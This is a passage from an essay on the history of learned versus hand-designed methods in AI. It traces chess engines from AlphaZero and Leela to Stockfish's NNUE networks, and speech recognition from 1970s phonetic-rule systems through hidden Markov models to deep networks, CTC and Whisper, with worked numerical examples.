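Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. Under the better conditions, AlphaZero's lead by the Elo formula fell from 100 points to 52. AlphaZero also won matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against Stockfish with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 TCEC final.

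The two programs still ran on different hardware. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero needs them or something similar, so no single machine would be fair to both. ChessBase compares each of AlphaZero's four TPUs to a graphics card costing about $1,200. Matches in which AlphaZero had less time better show how much the hardware mattered. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but lost with a thirtieth. The hardware could explain the result only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage in speed.

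Romstad also called the "four hours" that AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish highly misleading, because its training used so much hardware.

AlphaZero won while examining about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggest that its network concentrated the search on the most promising moves. AlphaZero also seems to have evaluated long-term prospects better. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before things went wrong.

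Silver and colleagues also explained why a neural network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with alpha-beta. A network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Monte Carlo tree search averages many estimates, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Alpha-beta looks for the best score, so if the network greatly overrates one position among millions, the program may choose a move because it leads there. This was a reasonable argument for replacing both the search and the evaluation in a chess engine, but Stockfish's programmers later kept alpha-beta and replaced only the evaluation.

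### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Romstad had thought volunteers might be able to build something similar by pooling their computers, and in early 2018 Linscott, who wrote Fishtest, started such a project. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes the result, Leela Chess Zero, as a reproduction of AlphaZero adapted from the Go program Leela Zero. Volunteers used their computers to generate its training games.

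In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in a TCEC final, the first time a self-taught engine had won a major public contest against the best hand-built one. But when Chess for All Ages discussed the two engines in July 2020, Stockfish 11, still with its hand-written evaluation, had recently beaten Leela in TCEC. The two approaches were then about equal, and both engines were far ahead of all others.

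### How NNUE works

The method that replaced hand-written evaluation in chess engines came from shogi. Most strong shogi programs already learned their evaluations, but they used weighted sums. Nasu (2018) points out in *EUNN* that such a sum cannot directly express that an arrangement of pieces is useful in one situation and wasted in another. A neural network can, but the large networks in use needed graphics processors and were hard to combine with alpha-beta search, which scores one position at a time.

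Nasu designed a network that could run on an ordinary processor as fast as the weighted sums. He called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed.

The version that Stockfish adopted in 2020 has two halves, one for each king. Each input stands for a fact such as "the white king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3", and is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. There are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each piece. With one unused input per king square, left over from shogi, each half has

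64 × (10 × 64 + 1) = 41,024 inputs

Even with every piece on the board, only 30 of these inputs are 1. Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds the lists for the inputs that are 1, plus a fixed list. This takes about 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each half.

After a move, the program can do much less work, because nearly all the inputs stay the same. It takes the old total v and calculates

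v(new) = v(old) − lists for inputs that became 0 + lists for inputs that became 1

If a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for the knight on g1 and adds the one for f3. That takes 512 operations for each half, a fifteenth of the original work. A capture also removes a piece, which changes one more input in each half. A king move changes every input in that king's half, so the program must recalculate that half.

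The two halves give 512 numbers, which pass through two layers of 32 units to a single output, the score. The engine has to compute these later layers in full for every position, but they have only 17,440 weights, compared with 10,502,144 in the first layer. They also use small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can multiply many of these at once.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network was trained on the scores of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. It learns to predict the result of such a search without running it, much as Samuel's checkers program had tried to do in the 1950s. The first Stockfish networks had to learn from searches that used the hand-written evaluation, so they picked up some of its chess knowledge through the training scores before surpassing it.

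### From an experiment to the only evaluation

Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer known as Nodchip, put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019 to show that it could work. Few people in computer chess noticed until May 2020, when a post on a chess forum drew volunteers to train and test networks. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that by July the NNUE version was stronger than the original, although it searched about half as fast.

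The team added the network to the official program on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast test games, the new evaluation won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. With eight threads and twice the time, it led by 89 points. Both sides used the same search and hardware, so these tests compare learned and hand-written evaluation much more cleanly than AlphaZero's matches did.

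Stockfish 12, released that September, used NNUE by default. Engine testers often have two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours between games. The Stockfish team expected version 12 to win at least ten times as many of these game pairs as it lost against version 11. Other engines, including Komodo's successor Dragon, adopted similar networks.

The hand-written evaluation remained in use for a while because it was faster than the network. A change in August 2020 gained about 20 points by using it for positions where one side was far ahead in material, which do not need an accurate score. Apart from that, the team left the old code unchanged for five releases, hoping that it might lead to new inputs for the network or help the search. According to the developers' note in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, it did neither.

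In 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the code. Removing it weakened the engine by about two Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. According to Stockfish's documentation, copied in a Lichess forum post, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, up from about 90 in 2020. The gap grew partly because the networks improved while nobody was working on the hand-written code, so 250 points overstates the difference between the two methods at their best.

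A programmer who maintained a variant of Stockfish wanted to keep the hand-written evaluation for weaker levels of play, where he thought it could imitate human thinking better than random mistakes could. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy and Corbit (2023) replied that he could keep the code in his own version.

In 2024, the Stockfish team announced version 16.1 as the first with a fully neural evaluation. It included a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge, which was the last job the hand-written code had still been doing.

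### Chess engines in 2026

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 in the team's tests. The team attributes some of the improvement to a new network design with inputs for pairs of pawns (Stockfish, 2026). It also removed some redundant inputs describing threats and dropped the smaller network. The team trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela, a project that set out to reproduce Stockfish's former rival, AlphaZero.

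People have therefore returned to choosing features. In 1950 Shannon subtracted half a point for a doubled pawn, and the Stockfish team has now added separate inputs for pairs of pawns. The team chose these inputs, but training sets their weights, and the later layers can make a pair's value depend on the rest of the position.

The reason for choosing inputs has also changed, because well-chosen inputs now serve to save computation. AlphaZero's large network could compute the relations between pieces from the board. Stockfish's network has to score millions of positions per second, so it is too small to do all of that work. Some knowledge of chess is therefore still useful, even with hundreds of billions of training positions.

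Stockfish also still uses alpha-beta search, along with many rules for searching unpromising moves less deeply. In 2017 these included rules based on the value of captured pieces and on whether a move gave check. Programmers wrote the rules and used test games to choose which to keep, as they had with the old evaluation. Stockfish's success with NNUE shows that alpha-beta can work very well with a neural network, despite the problem of large errors, if the network is fast enough.

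Other researchers have tried removing search from play. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, a neural network in which each part of the input draws on every other part with learned weights. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess while considering only the positions its next move could produce. However, it had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching, so its knowledge still came from search. Later that year, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched the earlier network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. Stockfish, which searches before every move, remains the strongest engine as of 2026.

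## Hidden Markov models against phonetic rules in speech recognition

Unlike a chess program, which receives the exact position of every piece, a speech recogniser receives only a sound wave, and nothing in the wave separates one word from the next. In *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, Makhoul and Schwartz give the example of "grey whales", a phrase whose recording shows no gap between the words. The same vowel occurs in both words but looks different in each because the sounds on either side alter it, an effect phoneticians call coarticulation.

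In the 1970s most speech recognition researchers relied on knowledge from phonetics and linguistics. Their programs cut the recording into segments and labelled each with likely phonemes, the 40 or so basic sounds of English. They then assembled the phonemes into words and used grammar and meaning to reject unlikely sentences.

### DARPA's programme of 1971 to 1976

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this approach in a five-year programme, Speech Understanding Research. It began in 1971, two years after John Pierce of Bell Labs had questioned in print whether the field was worth pursuing. The planners set unusually specific goals for 1976. A program should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow task, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. A sentence counted as understood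 if the program worked out the request, even if it got a word wrong.

Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, it consisted of about a dozen separate modules, each with one kind of knowledge. The modules posted their guesses in a shared store called the blackboard, and a scheduler decided which guess to work on next. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the program worked roughly as follows:

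1. It cut the recording into segments such as silences, vowel-like peaks and hisses, and compared each segment with 98 labels for speech sounds.
2. It grouped the segments into types of syllable and looked up words containing them, typically about 50 candidates per syllable.
3. It joined likely neighbours into short phrases, including "and Feldman" at the end of the sentence.
4. It extended the best phrases with the help of the grammar, which allowed 100 words before "and Feldman". The program rejected 76 of these because they did not fit the sound, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest among the rest.
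5. It joined the growing phrase to "Are any", checked some rivals such as "Are Reddy cited by", and turned the winning sentence into a database query.

The early steps were unreliable. Step 2 found only about 75% of the words the speaker had said, so later steps had to recover the rest.

HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the research company BBN, worked in a similar way but answered questions about travel plans. It combined the evidence from its modules more rigorously, using probability theory. One of its search strategies guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would be the one it rated highest. The System Development Corporation (SDC) entered a third system, and Carnegie Mellon entered a second one of its own, Harpy. Erman and colleagues give these results for 1976:

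| System | Test sentences | Average choice of next word | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the goals. HWIM and SDC had much looser grammars and did not adjust to each speaker, so their results do not show that they were worse designs. Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable because they used the same task and test data. But the 9% error rate is only two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences with the simpler grammar.

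### Why Harpy did best

Harpy combined most of its knowledge before it processed any speech. A separate program compiled one network from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the rules for how sounds change between words. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence in one possible pronunciation. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computing time to build.

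Harpy recognized speech by finding the path that best matched the recording. It used a beam search, which follows many paths at once. After each segment of sound, the program extended every surviving path and added a score for how well the new node matched. It then dropped any path whose score was too much worse than the best one. More paths survived where the sound was ambiguous than where it was clear. The program typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

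The single network came from Dragon, which James Baker first demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon was one of the first speech recognisers based on a hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model in which unseen states follow one another with set probabilities and each produces observable output. It searched every sentence in the grammar, in every pronunciation and at every speed, without a scheduler or a beam. Baker (1975) reports in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* that Dragon got 49% of sentences and 83% of words right on five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words.

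Hearsay-I, an earlier blackboard system from the same university, got an average of 31% of sentences and 55% of words right over a range of tasks, according to Reddy. Dragon was more accurate but five to ten times slower. Hearsay-I did much better when its developers had trained it carefully for a task. In spoken chess, where it could use the board position to reject meaningless moves, it got 93% of words right.

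Bruce Lowerre built Harpy after studying which design choices mattered in these two systems. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains that Harpy kept Dragon's network but removed the probabilities of moving between states and replaced Dragon's exhaustive search with beam search.

Erman and colleagues thought Harpy beat Hearsay-II for three reasons. Harpy's efficient search could keep more alternatives, so it was less likely to discard the right sentence early. Harpy also had better rules for the boundaries between words, an advantage they considered an accident of how the two projects had developed. And its developers had tested and tuned it more, partly because each test took fewer resources. Discarding the right answer early had also been the weakness of selective search in chess.

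### Sutton's account of the contest

The 1976 results of DARPA's speech programme do not fit well with Sutton's description of it as a contest that HMMs won by doing much more computation. People supplied Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and boundary rules, and the system lacked the transition probabilities of an HMM. It also used the least computation of the four finalists while recognising speech. Dragon, the true HMM, was not a finalist, and IBM did its statistical work outside the programme.

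The account fits Dragon's lead over Hearsay-I better, although that comparison involved only two systems at one university, with small vocabularies. Sutton is also right that a simple, broad search beat an elaborate, selective one. But Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. HMMs did beat the rule-based systems about ten years later.

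### Choosing the most probable words

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, later known for his joke about firing linguists, treated recognition as a problem of probability. *Efficient Search Techniques in LVCSR* (1996) states the aim: given the sound A, choose the words W with the highest probability P(W|A). By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(W) × P(A|W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore it and choose the words that maximise

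P(W) × P(A|W)

Engineers call this the noisy-channel formula because it treats speech as a message that noise has distorted. P(W) is the probability that someone would say these words, and P(A|W) is the probability that the words would produce this sound. Suppose P(A|W) is 0.003 for "grey veils" and 0.002 for "grey whales", but people say "grey whales" ten times as often. The product of the two probabilities is then nearly seven times as large for "grey whales", so the program chooses that phrase.

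An n-gram model supplies P(W) by predicting each word from the previous n − 1 words, so a trigram model uses the previous two. If "the grey" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "whale" follows it 20 times, a trigram model gives "whale" a probability of 0.02 after "the grey". The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities. An n-gram model cannot represent a grammatical link between distant words, but it needs only text for training, typically millions of words. Its designers must reserve some probability for word combinations that the text does not contain.

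An HMM supplies P(A|W), the probability of the acoustic data A given the words W. Every 10 milliseconds, the program measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency and, in the simplest version, finds the closest of 256 stored patterns. Each phoneme has a small model, often with three states for its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability of producing each pattern, and probabilities of repeating or moving to the next state. Because a state can repeat for several 10-millisecond intervals, the same model covers fast and slow speech. The program chains phoneme models into words and words into sentences.

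### Finding the best path

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. Take a model of the word "see" with one state for each sound, S and E, and only two kinds of output, a hiss and a voiced sound:

| State | Produces a hiss | Produces a voiced sound | Stays | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4, to E |
| E | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3, to the next word |

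The speaker starts in S, and the recording has four frames: hiss, voiced, hiss, voiced. For each frame and state, the algorithm keeps only the highest-scoring path to that state. A path's score is its previous score times the probability of the move times the probability of the output. In the second frame, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 for S and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 for E.

| Frame | Sound | Best score in S | Best score in E |
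|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiss | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Voiced | 0.096 | 0.288, from S |
| 3 | Hiss | 0.0461 | 0.0202, from E |
| 4 | Voiced | 0.0055 | 0.0166, from S |

After two frames, E is ahead, which would mean the vowel had already begun. The hiss in the third frame makes this less likely. In the last frame, the best route into E comes from S, with a probability of 0.0461 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0166, compared with 0.0202 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0127 from E. Tracing the route back gives S, S, S, E, so the second frame was probably noise in the middle of the "s". A program that fixed its segments first could have put the boundary in the wrong place and never corrected it.

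Although the number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the length of the recording, the Viterbi algorithm's computation grows only in proportion to the number of frames and the number of states. Large systems reduce this computation further with Harpy's beam search.

### Training without marked boundaries

Hearsay-II also learned some of its numbers from data, including the probabilities in its syllable rules. But people first had to mark and label the segments in its training recordings. The Baum-Welch algorithm, which Leonard Baum and colleagues developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the late 1960s, trains an HMM without these marks. It needs only the recordings, a transcript of the words and a pronunciation dictionary.

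Training starts with rough values for all the probabilities. Suppose they are the ones in the example. Three routes lead from S in the first frame to E in the last:

| Route | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S, E | 0.0166 | 52% |
| S, S, E, E | 0.0024 | 8% |
| S, E, E, E | 0.0127 | 40% |

Baum-Welch weights each of the three routes by its share. The first frame counts fully towards S, the second counts 0.60 (the first two routes together) and the third 0.52. S therefore accounts for 2.12 frames, of which 1.52 are hisses. The probability that S produces a hiss changes from 0.8 to 1.52/2.12, or 0.72. The algorithm updates the other probabilities in the same way, then repeats the process with the new values. In practice, it adds up the counts from many recordings before each update.

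Statisticians call this general method expectation-maximisation. The first step calculates the expected counts for the hidden states, and the second chooses the probabilities that best fit those counts. Repeating these steps leads to values that no small change would improve, though a different starting point might lead to better ones. Makhoul and Schwartz say that about five rounds are usually enough, and that training takes a lot of computing but little human labour.

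### The crossover in the 1980s

Few laboratories used HMMs at first. In 1980 researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses explained the method at a workshop, which prompted BBN and AT&T to start work on it. DARPA began a new speech programme in 1984. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the manager Charles Wayne organised the new funding around shared evaluations. The same history quotes Robert Mercer of IBM as saying in 1985 that "there is no data like more data."

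BBN, which had built HWIM, later built Byblos. In *The BBN BYBLOS Continuous Speech Recognition System*, Schwartz, Barry and colleagues describe how it uses separate HMMs for the same phoneme in different contexts. In "grey whales", for example, the "ay" between "r" and "w" has a different model from the "ay" between "w" and "l". These separate models roughly halved the word error rate.

Makhoul and Schwartz write that HMMs became superior soon after 1984, and they cite a 1986 paper on this work. Both worked at BBN, so results from other laboratories are a useful check. *Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989), from Bell Labs, reports that several systems with a 1,000-word vocabulary could recognise 90 to 95% of words from unfamiliar speakers, and gives HMMs as one of the reasons. The best date for the crossover is about 1986, some 12 years after Dragon.

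Rule-based work continued. In *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop, Alexander Rudnicky and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon describe a recogniser that still labelled phonemes first. More than 150 rules generated alternative pronunciations for its dictionary. One rule let the "i" in "Columbia" be either a full vowel or a "y" sound.

Carnegie Mellon's next major recogniser, Sphinx, used HMMs. Its main test came from DARPA's Resource Management collection, in which people read out sentences about naval operations. The results depended heavily on the grammar's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the program has to choose from at each point. Lee (1990), in *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, reports these word error rates for a vocabulary of 997 words:

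| Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 997 (no grammar) | 29% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 20 | 4% |

*The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) describes a version that also modelled how neighbouring words blend together. Its error rate was 18% without a grammar and 4% with a grammar of perplexity 60. Raj Reddy, who had helped build both Hearsay systems and Harpy, co-wrote the paper.

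Harpy's word error rate in 1976 was 3%, slightly lower than Sphinx's, but Harpy had adjusted to each speaker using 20 training sentences. When Reddy's group tested it with general settings on 20 speakers, ten of them new, its error rate was 7% on spoken digits alone. Sphinx had a lower error rate than that with a vocabulary of nearly a thousand words, without adjusting to the speaker.

### Why the error rates kept falling

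Word error rates in DARPA's programme fell by a factor of five in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz credit shared recordings, better models of sound, better models of language and faster experiments. Every six to nine months, the laboratories tested their systems on the same material and then shared their methods. Faster computers and search algorithms cut the time for an experiment by several orders of magnitude, so a researcher could run a large test overnight and change the program the next day.

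Cheaper computation was therefore important, as Sutton argues, but it was one of several causes. More data did not always help. Quadrupling the training speech halved the error rate on Resource Management, perhaps because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On a later collection of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the training speech brought no significant improvement.

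### The phonetic knowledge that remained

HMMs removed the rules for cutting speech into segments and labelling them, but they still contained a lot of phonetic knowledge:

- People wrote a dictionary that spelled out the pronunciation of every word in phonemes, with alternatives where speakers differ.
- The phonemes themselves came from linguistics. The training process did not discover them.
- Models for different contexts relied on knowledge of coarticulation. With 40 phonemes there are 40³, or 64,000, possible combinations of a phoneme and its two neighbours, but only a few thousand might occur in practice. Designers could group similar contexts by how and where the mouth forms each sound.
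- The measurements imitated hearing. The ear's frequency scale is roughly linear up to 1,000 hertz and logarithmic above that, so programs stretched the spectrum to match. They then reduced each frame to about a dozen numbers describing the spectrum's overall shape.

Some of this knowledge was very valuable. Context models halved the error rate, the same reduction that four times as much training speech gave on Resource Management. Designers halved it again by adding each measurement's change over time as an extra input. The original measurements already contained this information, but HMMs made poor use of it because each state scores its frames separately.

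## Neural networks replace the parts of the speech recogniser

In 2009 the standard speech recogniser was still an HMM system assembled from separately designed parts. Over the next eight years, neural networks replaced these parts one by one. Sutton treats this as a further step in the same direction, with less human knowledge and more computation and data. But some of the replaced parts were themselves learned, so the narrower question is whether a learning program does better when people prepare less of the work for it.

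### The standard recogniser of about 2009

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical system for telephone calls. For each frame of sound, the system computed 13 numbers describing the spectrum, then compressed these and their changes over time into 39 numbers. Gaussian mixtures then scored how well the frame fitted each HMM state. The pronunciation dictionary and trigram language model worked as in earlier HMM systems.

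A Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve, and a mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. If speakers tend to pronounce a vowel in two ways, a mixture can have a peak for each. This system had 40 Gaussians for each of 9,304 states, about 372,000 in all, and learned their positions and widths from 309 hours of calls. Mixtures worked best when the input numbers were roughly independent, so engineers had designed the sound features partly to meet this condition.

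### Why the hybrids of 1990 had not won

Several researchers had already replaced the mixtures with a neural network around 1990, leaving the rest of the recogniser the same. The network takes a few frames and estimates the probability of each HMM state given the sound. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's output by the state's overall frequency gives a number proportional to the probability the HMM needs. Suppose the network gives 0.30 to a silence state that fills 20% of the recordings and 0.10 to a "t" state that fills 1%. The scores are 1.5 and 10, so the sound fits "t" better.

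These early networks had a single hidden layer, because neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data. They were not accurate enough to replace the mixtures, and mostly supplied them with extra features. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, calls the period that followed a "20-year dry-spell".

A later experiment on the Switchboard collection of telephone calls shows how little one layer offered. Every system learned from the same 309 hours, and the networks all had about 44 million weights:

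| Method of scoring states | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame | 26.0% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1% |

Even with modern computers, the single-layer network beat the mixtures by only about one point. The extra layers were worth another five.

### The experiments of 2009 to 2012

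The revival began on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud, on which researchers measure phoneme errors. In 2009 a team presented networks with up to eight hidden layers. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury report in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that these networks were only slightly better than the best existing system but made very different errors, which encouraged further work. Later versions reached a phoneme error rate of 20.7%, compared with 21.7% for a highly tuned Gaussian system.

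The team first trained each layer, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below, then trained the whole network to recognise HMM states. Training was so slow that nobody could test which steps mattered. Researchers later found that, with plenty of labelled speech, starting from carefully scaled random weights worked almost as well as training the layers without labels first.

In November 2012, research groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their results together in the article by Hinton and colleagues:

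| Task | Hours of training speech | Error rate with Gaussian mixtures | Error rate with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0%, with much more data | 12.3% |

The Gaussian systems had at least as much training data, so more data cannot explain these gains. On Switchboard, a Gaussian system that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and adapted to each speaker still had an error rate of 17.1%. The networks needed much more computation, and graphics processors made their training 10 to 100 times faster.

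The deep networks also relied on the systems they were replacing. A Gaussian recogniser first had to label each training frame with its HMM state, and more accurate labels produced a better network. In voice search, predicting states that depended on the neighbouring phonemes was crucial, and the network took this set of states from the old recogniser.

Other hand-built parts lost their value. Replacing the compressed sound features with simple measurements of the energy in each frequency band cut the error rate on TIMIT by 1.7 percentage points. Adapting to individual speakers, which had helped Gaussian systems a great deal, helped neural networks surprisingly little.

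Companies adopted the method about three years after the first TIMIT results. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies) reports that Microsoft put it into a service for searching audio and video, cutting errors by 10 to 20% and processing time by about 30%. Google released it on Android phones in mid-2012 and cut errors by over 20%. But Google's voicemail transcription kept Gaussian mixtures until 2015, when new networks and retrained language models roughly halved its errors (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*).

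### Training without an HMM

These recognisers still needed an HMM, a dictionary and a state label for every frame. Alex Graves and colleagues had published a way to do without them in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). With this method, known as CTC, a network can learn from recordings and their transcripts to output letters directly.

For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank", which stands for no new letter. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. A double letter therefore needs a blank in the middle, or "hello" would become "helo". Suppose a recording has three frames and the only letters are "n" and "o":

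| Frame | n | o | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Five sequences turn into "no":

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| n, blank, o | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.108 |
| n, o, blank | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.090 |
| n, n, o | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.081 |
| n, o, o | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.081 |
| blank, n, o | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.041 |

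The probability of "no" is their sum, 0.40. The most probable single sequence is n, blank, blank, at 0.12, which gives "n". But the probabilities of all the sequences for "n" add up to only 0.27, so "no" is the better answer. If the correct transcript is "no", training adjusts the weights to raise its probability, and nobody has to mark where the "o" begins.

For 50 letters and 100 frames there are almost 10⁴⁰ sequences. The program avoids listing them all by merging those that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) shows that CTC is closely related to an HMM in which all permitted moves between states are equally likely. CTC therefore largely kept the idea of the HMM, but simplified it and built it into the network's training.

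CTC is prone to spelling mistakes because the network predicts each symbol without using its predictions for the others. If someone says "triple A", both "triple A" and "AAA" are correct transcripts, but one that starts with "A" should be very unlikely to continue with "riple". A separate language model can correct many of these mistakes.

In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) used a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. They cut the error rate on TIMIT to 17.7%, a record at the time.

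### Deep Speech and the price of dropping the dictionary

Baidu's Deep Speech applied CTC on a much larger scale. It had no phonemes and no pronunciation dictionary. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, compared it with other systems on the full Switchboard test, which includes harder calls between friends and relatives:

| System | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
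| Gaussian mixtures with HMM | 300 | 25.8% |
| Best deep network with HMM | 300 | 18.4% |
| Deep Speech | 300 | 25.9% |
| Another deep network with HMM | 2,000 | 19.9% |
| Deep Speech | 2,300 | 16.0% |

When trained on 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech was no better than the old Gaussian system and far behind the best hybrid, but when trained on 2,300 hours, it beat every published result. The systems also differed in other ways, and the 2,300-hour version averaged four networks, but the results suggest that the dictionary and HMM mainly made up for a shortage of data.

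Deep Speech still used an n-gram language model, because its network often spelled words as they sound. For example, the network wrote "arther n tickets for the game", which the language model corrected to "are there any tickets for the game". The developers also put a lot of work into the training data. They mixed in thousands of noise clips, and played loud noise through headphones to the people being recorded, because people change their voices in noisy places. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a successor that recognised both English and Mandarin, and reports that the team needed essentially no expert knowledge of either language.

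### Models that write the text directly

Another design uses attention, learned weights that pick out the parts of the recording relevant to the next piece of text. One network turns the sound into a series of internal descriptions. A second produces the transcript piece by piece, using the descriptions selected by attention and the text so far. Because each piece depends on the text before it, the network can learn that "AAA" and "triple A" are separate ways to transcribe the same speech.

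Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) tested this design on Google voice searches in *Listen, Attend and Spell*. The model's word error rate was 14.1% on its own and 10.3% with a separate language model, compared with 8.0% for the best neural-HMM system. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained a model on 12,500 hours of speech and reached 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for Google's conventional production system. They achieved this by using better training methods and having the model write fragments of words instead of single letters.

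The new system's error rate was 5.8% without a separate language model, so it no longer needed one to beat the older system. A language model still helped a little because text is much easier to collect than transcribed speech. *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017) compares about 15 million transcribed voice searches with the billion or more words used to train a typical language model.

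### Claims of human-level transcription

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system transcribed telephone calls as well as people do. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports word error rates of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for professional transcribers on Switchboard, where strangers discuss an assigned topic. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk freely, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

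IBM then measured the accuracy of human transcribers itself and disagreed. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that nobody had yet reached parity on Switchboard and that parity was "a distant dream" on CallHome. Nearly all the available training calls were between strangers, so the programs had little training on calls between people who knew each other, like those in CallHome.

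The same problem affected read speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues note in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) that Deep Speech 2 had already beaten people on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, with an error rate of 5.3% against their 5.8%. By 2022 the best error rate on that part was 1.4%. Yet models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a person on its recordings made about twice as many errors as a person on other collections. Unlike the models, the human listeners had not practised on thousands of similar recordings, so the two scores measured different abilities.

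### Whisper

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve this with more varied data. They trained Whisper, a standard transformer, on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. That was over 100 times as much audio as a recent effort had gathered by combining seven carefully transcribed collections. Whisper came close to human accuracy and robustness on collections it had not trained on, without any adjustment for each one.

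Whisper's team did a good deal of data filtering, so *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) is only partly right to take the model as evidence that scale and diversity can replace careful curation. The team wrote rules to remove transcripts made by other speech recognisers; these transcripts often lack commas or use only capitals. They also inspected the sources on which an early version made the most errors, and found many incomplete or badly timed transcripts. Because many transcripts included speakers' names, Whisper learned to invent names, and the team had to train it not to.

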